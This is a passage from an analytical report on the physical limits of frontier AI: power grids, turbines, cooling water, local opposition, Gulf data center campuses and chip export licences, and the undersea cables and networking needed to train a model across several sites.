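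Equipment is also scarce. Large transformers, which raise or lower voltage, take more than two years and sometimes five to arrive in North America, up from about one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order, and skilled workers are hard to find. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold out through 2028. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA.

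The grid operator PJM serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and much of Appalachia, the country's largest gas-producing region. The region has more gas than it can burn but too few power plants. PJM pays plants in advance to be available, and its auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliable service, EconoTimes reports. That is about as much power as seven campuses the size of OpenAI's in Abilene would use.

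Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country, partly because of its rules. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect before anyone upgrades the surrounding lines, then tells it to cut output when those lines are full.

Texas also has a larger and more varied power supply than most states. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) compares projected data center demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The resulting index is below 0.10 for Texas, between 0.20 and 0.30 for Virginia, above 0.25 for Oregon and close to 0.5 for Ireland. The study used language models to predict the locations of new sites from company reports and news, so the exact values call for some caution. Texas benefits from gas, wind and sunshine, but Appalachian gas has not given PJM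 a similar advantage.

### Abilene and Memphis

A developer can avoid the queue by generating power on its own site ("behind the meter"). OpenAI's project in Abilene did this for part of its first phase. The developers planned about 360 megawatts of gas turbines and received their first permit within two weeks of applying. The first phase, of 147 megawatts, had power after 13 months, about three months before the first building was running. By December 2025 the site had more than 200 megawatts of AI computers.

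Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, moved faster in Memphis. It put its first Colossus supercomputer in an empty appliance factory and said it had the machine running in 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines and ran them before regulators issued air permits. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give the turbines' capacity as roughly 460 megawatts.

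That is about one and a half times the 300 megawatts that Pilz and colleagues give for the first Colossus. A site that makes its own power needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, and the IEA calculates that it must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses. Memphis falls within that range, but it isn't a clean test because the site also takes power from the grid and has kept growing.

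Using on-site power instead of the grid saves a developer about a year. Among the American sites in Epoch AI's data for which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had start dates, those relying on their own power took an average of 13 months to start operating, and those relying on the grid took 25. The data probably overrepresent fast projects, so Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy used 18 and 30 months in their estimates, which leaves the same 12-month difference. At the recent pace, the compute of the largest site increases 3.3-fold in that extra year.

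This shortcut is getting slower too, and developers now have to join another queue to get turbines. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects for American data centers have started clearing land or building. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity worldwide by 2030.

### The price of power and the price of waiting

Computing equipment costs a large AI data center far more than electricity. A one-gigawatt site uses 8.76 TWh a year, which costs $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and $876 million at $100. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost. For Abilene's $31.2 billion, that would be $25 billion, or about $6.2 billion a year if the equipment lasts four years. That is 14 times the cost of power at the lower price and seven times at the higher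 one. The investment firm New Street Research also estimates a ratio of about seven, using fairly high power costs. Electricity would have to cost about $710 per megawatt-hour to match the equipment, around eight times what American factories pay on average.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, built a financial model at the Carnegie Endowment to compare the price of power with the cost of delay. It follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center for twelve years in each of ten countries. The chips and the income from renting them out are the same everywhere, while construction costs, power prices, taxes and the time needed to start operating differ. The model averages two cases, starting on gas turbines and waiting for the grid, and discounts future income by about 6 percent a year. In the model, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

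| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Typical state tax breaks end | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| The climate is hot instead of as cool as Finland's | $60 million |

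The United Arab Emirates has the shortest estimated time to first operation, at 22 months, not counting the effects of the Iran war. The United States is second at 24 months, followed by Finland, Canada and India. Germany is last at 42 months. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place.

Marshall lists a cool climate among the things that help a state become an AI power, and the table suggests that it is worth about 0.6 percent of a site's value. Cheap power is worth more. The price of power matters almost as much as a year's delay, so a country where power costs three times as much would lose more from the higher price than from opening a year late. This ranking also depends on strong demand. The model assumes that an hour on one of Nvidia's GB200 processors initially rents for $10. If that price fell a lot, a year's delay would cost less, while the power bill would stay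 the same.

The model probably understates how much waiting hurts frontier developers, though. A 100-megawatt site is too small to train a leading AI model, and the estimate includes lost income but not lost ground to rivals. Doubling the price of power would raise the yearly cost of a campus like Abilene by 5 to 7 percent. By the earlier method for converting cost into delay, that would set a developer back two or three weeks, compared with a year if the campus opened a year late.

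### Cooling with water or with electricity

In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) describes cooling as a series of loops. Liquid or air picks up heat from the chips and passes it to a second loop, and equipment outside the building releases the heat, usually into the air. This last step determines most of the water use.

In evaporative cooling, a tower sprays warm water into moving air, and the part that evaporates carries heat away. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat takes up to 1.5 litres. A site that removed a full gigawatt of heat this way would evaporate about 36 million litres, or 9.5 million gallons, a day. Some heat leaves by warming the air, which reduces evaporation, but the tower must also drain some water to remove built-up minerals.

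A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over sealed pipes. It needs almost no water after it is first filled. But it cannot cool the liquid in the pipes below the temperature of the air, so on hot days many data centers have to run chillers, which are large refrigerators, and use much more electricity.

Companies often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", which only means that the same liquid keeps circulating in a particular set of pipes. Masanet warns that such a system can still consume water, because the loop can pass its heat to a tower that evaporates water. Filling the main cooling loop of a 100-megawatt data center takes only 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

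Engineers measure the electricity penalty as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) takes 1.2 as typical of efficient evaporative cooling, tests dry cooling at values up to 2.0, and finds dry cooling most attractive at 1.5 or below. At Abilene's scale, with 824 megawatts for the computers, raising PUE from 1.2 to 1.5 would take another 247 megawatts. At $50 per megawatt-hour, this would add $108 million a year, less than 2 percent of the yearly cost of the equipment. Getting the extra power is the bigger problem. On a fixed one-gigawatt connection, the same change would reduce the number of chips the site could power by a fifth.

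Data centers can therefore use water to save scarce electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large technology company's new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent during the summer peak. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that some evaporative cooling at peak times could allow 10 to 30 gigawatts more computing capacity by 2030 than dry cooling alone.

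Newer chips may weaken this trade-off. Masanet notes that if a rack can take cooling liquid at 45°C, outside air of up to 40°C can cool it without a chiller. Most places stay below 40°C for most of the year, and even Abilene exceeds it only on its hottest afternoons. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) estimates that evaporative cooling for China's AI data centers would use 192 billion litres of water in 2028, and argues that warmer liquid and dry coolers could avoid most of that. Older data centers would still need their cooling towers.

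Masanet also shows why estimates of AI's water use disagree so widely. Estimates for American data centers can differ 24-fold depending on which of the methods researchers have used is chosen. Many estimates include water that evaporates at power plants and reservoirs. One data source gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour for hydropower when all of a reservoir's evaporation is attributed to electricity, but about 4 after subtracting what would have evaporated without the dam and dividing the rest between electricity and the reservoir's other uses.

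Han and colleagues project that data centers will take 80 to 150 billion gallons of water from local systems in 2030, only 0.6 to 1.1 percent of what American public water systems withdraw. But a site's use on its hottest day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten, and a town has to size its pipes and treatment plant for that day. Nationwide, data centers could need between 697 and 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million. The new capacity needed would fall to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day if data centers used 10 percent less water per unit of computing each year.

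The strain on water supplies is concentrated in particular places. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the town's water. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, possibly all of the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water", a water authority official said. In Indiana, a project to bring more water to an industrial district will take about six years and cost over $1 billion. A large data center there may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when it gets its 8 million gallons a day.

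Han and colleagues value all the new water capacity at around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion if data centers grow quickly. Five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion this year, so they could afford either amount. The difficulty, as with the grid, is that new capacity takes years to build. A developer that can't wait can choose dry cooling if it can find the extra power. Han and colleagues cite a consultancy's forecast that within five years water will matter more than power in choosing sites. That seems doubtful if most new racks can be cooled with warm liquid.

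### Forty of forty-one

Developers also need permission from the people who live nearby. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Elsewhere, voters either banned data centers or stopped planned ones.

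Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data centers in ballot measures. These voters don't represent the whole country, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which usually start where opponents have already organized. But the margin is large, and the complaints are similar from place to place. Betz (2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

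The worry about bills is reasonable in some places. The IEA finds that new demand can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, but can lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. In Memphis, the turbines that let Colossus start quickly also drew opposition from local groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution, and Mahoney traces much of the national movement to that fight.

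Forty towns cannot keep frontier AI out of a country with more than 3,000 counties, because a frontier developer needs only a few very large sites and can build them where officials welcome it. The ten states did not include Texas, Tennessee, Indiana or Louisiana, where companies have put several of their largest campuses.

A state government could do more. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, though a US senator has no vote on a state tax. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state tax breaks costs a site about 60 percent as much as a year's delay, so a one-year moratorium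 would harm developers more than losing the tax breaks. It would also block them in Texas, the state that has been quickest to supply them with electricity.

A national halt would have larger effects. If the United States added no AI compute for a year while Chinese developers increased theirs 3.3-fold, the sixfold American lead would shrink to less than twofold. But American companies would still own the new chips and could install them in Canada, Finland or the Gulf, and models they trained there would still count as American. A halt would therefore move a good deal of compute abroad before it pushed the United States off the frontier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed is unlikely to take effect.

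### China's spare power

Chinese officials can override local opposition far more easily than American officials can, and China has been building power plants much faster. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. By China's official figures, its electricity use rose 6.8 percent in 2024, or more than 600 TWh. That is more than the IEA expects US use to grow in five years.

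Chinese AI uses very little of this power. China's official total for computing capacity in June equaled about 2.2 million H100s. Even if all of it ran as inefficiently as Huawei's site at Horinger, it would draw about 5.8 gigawatts, or 51 TWh a year, roughly half a percent of the country's electricity generation.

Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei's current chips would take about 3.9 gigawatts at one site, which an American developer would struggle to get from any grid this decade. China could probably supply it. But the site would also need nearly 2 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei will make only about 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds this year.

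## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: energy and money without their own chips

China has electricity to spare but too few advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have gas, sunshine, empty land and some of the world's richest state funds, and since late 2025 the United States has let both buy Nvidia's best AI chips. If energy, land and capital were enough to build frontier AI, these two states should be catching up.

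Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the UAE's oil, has already tried to buy its way into chipmaking. In 2009 it took over the American company AMD's fabs, turned them into GlobalFoundries, and has since put billions of dollars into them. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018 because of their cost. The Gulf's AI plans therefore rely on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes.

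### One campus nearly ready, others at an early stage

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the biggest project, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, during Donald Trump's visit that May. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI will use the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025), G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center.

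As of mid-November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working capacity at the site. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with a combined 200 megawatts, were complete. Engineers are now testing them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The head of Abu Dhabi's investment fund Mubadala had promised them by the end of September, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The two buildings provide only 200 of the 500 megawatts that the UAE's embassy in Washington still advertises for 2026.

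Epoch AI expects the two buildings to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site and about 17 percent of Colossus 2. It expects the site to reach its full gigawatt, with 2 million H100-equivalents, in January 2028. If the compute at the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, that site will have about 6 million by then.

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. It plans more than 6 gigawatts, but its projects are at an earlier stage.

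| Project | Planned capacity | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW | First 200 MW built, under test |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | Under redesign since the Iran war |
| Khazna (a G42 company), Ajman | 100 MW | Due in December |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, perhaps 200 | Out to tender in October |

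The Saudi entries come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain and DataVolt both want foreign customers. DataVolt aims to export compute from its $1 billion data center, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026). Humain's first customer for its AI campus at Neom is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

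Humain also agreed in October to buy about 27,000 more Nvidia GPUs, which will need 84 megawatts (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). If all were Blackwells, they would equal about 68,000 H100s, slightly less than Horinger. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

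Two loans that Humain signed in November give a better idea of its pace. One, for up to $293 million, pays for GPUs that will use about 25 megawatts. The other, for up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could supply a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that a substation is safer collateral, because it lasts for decades and needs no American licence.

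### Power and water in the desert

At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Running at five gigawatts all year, it would use 44 TWh, roughly the output of the country's four nuclear reactors. The UAE has the money and the sun to add that much power. A state-owned developer is building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels, with enough batteries to deliver one gigawatt around the clock, for about $6 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for a one-gigawatt data center.

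Heat is a harder engineering problem. Air-cooled halls cannot handle the newest chips, even in places cooler than Abu Dhabi. S&P Global (2025) describes a Khazna site there that cools its racks with walls of fans and averages about 8 kilowatts per rack, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells draws more than 120 kilowatts. Khazna has therefore put liquid cooling into its Ajman site, as MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reports.

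According to Masanet, outside air of up to 40°C can cool a rack fed with liquid at 45°C. On ordinary summer afternoons in Abu Dhabi, the air is hotter than 40°C, so the operator has to run chillers or evaporate water. The water has to come from the sea because the UAE has almost no rivers.

Desalination plants push seawater through a membrane at high pressure, which takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. At 1.5 litres (0.0015 cubic metres) per kilowatt-hour of heat, the energy needed to make a cooling tower's water is

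0.0015 × 3.5 ≈ 0.005 kilowatt-hours

or about half a percent of the heat removed. Making the water for a one-gigawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would take about 5 megawatts and 4 percent of the output of Abu Dhabi's largest desalination plant. Drier cooling that raised the site's PUE from 1.2 to 1.5 would take 300 megawatts.

Even in a desert, cooling with water is the cheap way to save electricity. Humidity limits how well it works, because a cooling tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach. On the Gulf coast, that is about 30°C on a hot, humid day, which is too warm for many air-cooled halls but fine for racks that accept liquid at 45°C. The climate makes data centers in the Gulf somewhat more expensive and less efficient, but it does not prevent countries from building them there.

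### What a chip licence costs

The United States has required licences to export advanced chips to both countries since 2023, largely because it feared the chips would end up in China. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes what the UAE has given up for access.

| Date | What Washington allowed | What the UAE or G42 gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 | G42 removed its Huawei equipment and gave Microsoft a board seat |
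| May 2025 | Reportedly, 500,000 top chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | A promise to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers |
| November 2025 | 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 | Security rules approved by the US Commerce Department |
| Early 2026 | First deliveries, by May | Membership of Pax Silica, and American monitoring of G42's chips |
| July 2026 | Purchases without a licence for approved buyers | Support in the Iran war, and a renewed promise to invest |

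Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports the chip quota. Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips* describes the security rules and a promise to match everything built in the UAE with an equal project in the United States. The UAE has pledged to invest a total of $1.4 trillion in the United States.

In October 2025 the first chip licences reportedly left G42 out, though a company spokesperson said it could house and own such chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In spring 2026 the State Department was still promising access only with "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

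The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE into the group of countries with the easiest access to sensitive American goods. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that AI chips are an exception. Everyone in the country still needs a licence for them except government agencies, eight American companies (including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft) and two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. State-owned corporations don't count as government agencies.

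The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. According to TNW, Bloomberg has reported that G42 executives are exploring the sale of a majority stake to American companies. No decision has been made public.

Saudi Arabia got a similar allowance of 35,000 chips for Humain in November 2025, after pledging to invest $600 billion in the United States and promising that Humain would not buy from Huawei. The July upgrade did not include it, so Humain still needs licences. Chinese developers are unlikely to rent much computing power in either country, because the November rule on remote access also applies to Gulf data centers.

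### Who controls the machines

A state hosts compute if the machines are on its territory. It controls that compute if it can decide who uses it and for what, and can keep it running when another government objects. By these definitions, the UAE will host a lot of compute and control much less of it.

G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, but OpenAI will use them. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American companies will operate the data centres". According to the embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 is also testing a system that would let American officials see in real time which customers are using its chips and for what. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the monitoring gives Washington the panopticon effect and the licences give it the chokepoint effect.

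Having the chips on its territory gives the UAE some leverage. In a serious dispute, the Emirati government could take over the buildings, and accelerators keep working for years. But it would get no more chips, no repairs from Nvidia and no access to OpenAI's newest models, so the threat would work at most once. Neither side has much reason to test it while OpenAI needs the power and the UAE needs the chips.

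Gulf investors have also put money into AI developers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, owns shares in OpenAI and sponsors an AI-focused fund (Zawya, *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a further stake in OpenAI as part of a $20 to $30 billion financing round (Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A minority shareholder gets a share of the profits, but not the model or the people who can train the next one.

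### Drones over the data centers

The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz also exposed data centers to Iranian drones and missiles. In March 2026, attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reported that in September Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted.

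Cloud companies protect customers by spreading each region over several separate groups of buildings. If each group has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance that two particular groups both fail is 1 in 10,000. The failures are not independent when an attacker targets both, and customers whose only backup was in a neighboring group had to move their work abroad.

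None of this affected frontier AI, since these sites sold ordinary cloud services. The threat to Stargate UAE is more serious for AI. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named it as a possible target and included a map. Reuters confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first two buildings will require about $3.8 billion in capital.

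Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans. The first phase will continue with extra protection, but the rest of the 5 gigawatts will probably be spread over several places instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. They are also adding interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said that work was proceeding as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

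Spreading computing across scattered sites makes training harder, since a large run works best on one campus. Such sites are much better suited to running customers' queries on finished models, though users abroad would still depend on the Gulf's undersea cables. The redesign may therefore push the UAE further toward serving models that others trained somewhere safer.

So far the war has delayed the Gulf's plans but not stopped them. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away". The first two buildings were delayed by a few months, but would still meet the original target of late 2026 if the chips and testing don't take long. In the Carnegie model, even an 18-month delay leaves the UAE fourth out of ten countries.

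This exposure comes closest to proving Deudney right. Cheap long-range drones have made the Gulf states' location more dangerous than it was when they sold themselves as safe havens. A data center in Texas has the same chips without a neighbor that poses this threat.

### Falcon, K2 and the people who train them

Training a leading model is different from hosting or controlling compute, and the UAE once came surprisingly close to doing it. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reported that it beat Google's PaLM, which was probably the best published model a year earlier, so the UAE arguably passed the twelve-month test.

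The institute trained Falcon on as many as 4,096 Nvidia A100s that it rented from Amazon, so it needed neither a Gulf data center nor Gulf electricity. The arithmetic in a training run is roughly

6 × parameters × words (or parts of words) read

because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when it learns from the error. Falcon read 3.5 trillion word parts, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, released six months earlier, took more than five times as many by Epoch AI's estimate. The institute's later Falcon models have been much smaller, with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and aim at efficiency.

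The UAE's other main model family is K2 (unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open models. They claimed that it matched much larger systems in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that its training data contained some of the test problems, and that the comparison gave K2 Think several attempts at each problem but its rivals only one.

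K2-V2, released that December, is better evidence, because the university trained all 70 billion parameters from scratch. The university reported performance close to that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which was eight months old. Adding China's average lag of seven months puts K2-V2 about 15 months behind the frontier, a little outside the twelve-month line. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, which Humain now develops, is mainly an Arabic-language model and does not compete at this level.

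Chips alone don't explain the gap. G42's reported quota of 100,000 top chips a year equals about 250,000 H100s. If they ran for 90 days at 35 percent of their peak speed, a typical figure for a large run, they would perform

250,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶

operations. That is about 180 times as many as Falcon 180B took, and on a par with the largest training runs of 2025. With one year's quota, the UAE could afford a serious attempt at the frontier, as long as G42 kept the chips instead of renting them to OpenAI.

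Determinists who expect the best-endowed states to lead have to explain why the Gulf hasn't built a frontier model. It has had large numbers of chips for only a few months, but Abu Dhabi has had the money, land and energy all along. It has been short of researchers who know how to train large models, and it has to hire most of them from abroad, so they can easily leave. Three who had worked on Falcon founded a company in Paris in 2023. As well as its K2 laboratory in Abu Dhabi, the university now has K2 laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, because many of the people it wants already live there.

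## Undersea cables: what training and using a model needs from them

Customers in Europe, Africa and India will reach the Gulf's new data centers mostly through undersea cables, which carry more than 99 percent of international data traffic, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. Marshall lists closeness to cable hubs among the things that help a state become an AI power. How much closeness helps depends on how much data must cross the sea, which ranges from a few kilobytes for a question to a billion gigabytes for some training methods.

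### Where the cables run and who repairs them

In deep water, an undersea cable is about as thick as a garden hose. It contains pairs of glass fibers, one for each direction, and amplifiers every 50 to 100 kilometres keep the signal strong. The research firm TeleGeography counts 607 systems in service and another 102 planned (Burdette, 2026, *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*). Only 14 cross the Atlantic. One of them, MAREA, runs from Virginia to Spain and can carry 200 terabits per second.

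Telephone companies used to own nearly all the cables, usually in groups. Google joined such a group for a cable that opened in 2010, and TeleGeography's *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* now also includes Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies can easily afford cables, since investment in new ones has averaged just over $2 billion a year, according to TeleGeography, far less than the companies' capital spending.

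Undersea cables cluster where the sea is narrow. Most cables between Europe and Asia run through the Red Sea and cross Egypt on land, where state-controlled Telecom Egypt charges for the crossing. Many of the cables that serve Southeast Asia and Hong Kong run through the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. In December 2006 an earthquake off southern Taiwan set off underwater landslides that broke nine cables there, and eleven ships needed 49 days to repair them. Several cables to Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

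Undersea cables are damaged three or four times a week, according to UN News (2026). Fishing and anchoring cause more than 80 percent of faults, the ITU says. Engineers on shore can find a break by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing its reflection. Light covers a kilometre of fiber in five microseconds, so a reflection that returns after five milliseconds has travelled 500 kilometres each way. A ship then hooks the cable, raises the broken ends, joins a new piece between them and lowers the cable again.

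Repairing a cable at sea usually takes days, but waiting for a ship and for the coastal state's permission can take months. Convergencialatina (2026) reports that an ITU advisory body, which finished its work in July, identified longer repair times and the concentration of cables in a few places as major problems.

### How much data each task moves

The table assumes a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which a large company can rent, and four bytes for each token (a word or part of a word) of text.

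| Task | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One question and answer, 1,000 word parts in all | 4 kilobytes | 3 microseconds |
| Copying a finished model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |
| Sending the text that DeepSeek used to train V3 | 59 terabytes | 13 hours |
| Keeping distant copies of V3 identical during training | 1.3 million terabytes | 32 years |

In training, several copies of a model read different text, and after each step they combine their adjustments so that they stay identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts V3's training at about 235,000 steps. If the copies were in different places and exchanged all 671 billion adjustments at 32 bits each, every site would have to send and receive

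2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits

at every step. That would take 72 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. DeepSeek's actual run, on a fast internal network, took 57 days from start to finish.

Using a model for text takes almost no cable capacity. A billion text conversations a day, at the size in the table, would average about 0.4 gigabits per second, or 1/500,000 of what MAREA can carry. Images and video need far more. A route 10,000 kilometres long adds only a tenth of a second to a round trip. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, argues that finished models need to run close to their users. That is true for live speech or controlling a robot, but someone reading a written answer would hardly notice the delay.

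Datasets with images and video can be so large that flying them on hard drives is faster than sending them over a network. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 4.8 million gigabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their company was renting Nvidia chips there. Sending the data at 10 gigabits per second would have taken 44 days.

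The heaviest traffic is inside each copy of the model. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part and passes results to other chips many times during a step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the outside links of one rack of 72 Nvidia chips at 28.8 terabits per second, so seven racks could fill MAREA. Better cables would not remove the delay. Light takes about 33 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic through MAREA, while *Agora*, by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), explains that large-scale training relies on delays of less than ten microseconds. Chips that share one copy of a model are therefore kept close together.

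### Training one model at several sites

Whole copies of a model can sit much further apart. The 100,000-chip cluster in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) already fills several neighboring buildings. Microsoft has used its own fiber on land to connect AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single site.

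Epoch AI worked out how far this could go. Its hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts, spread over 23 sites near American gas plants with spare capacity, and trains a model of 72 trillion parameters. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fiber joins the sites, with 6,000 terabits per second between neighbors. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, so at 16 bits per adjustment each exchange takes

0.024 + (72 × 10¹² × 16) / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

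compared with 4.8 seconds of computing per step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they run out of places with enough power, because a network brings more permits, more complicated software and more things that can fail.

This run could be spread across a continent, but spreading it across an ocean would be difficult. Its links have 30 times MAREA's capacity, and over MAREA each exchange would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the computing. A model the size of V3 would be much easier to train across an ocean. If it had all of MAREA's capacity, each exchange would take about 0.2 seconds, compared with roughly 21 seconds of computing per step in DeepSeek's run.

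Developers can also reduce the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. The sites then share only how far their copies have moved, and the average gives the direction in which to move the shared model:

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ_start − θₘ)

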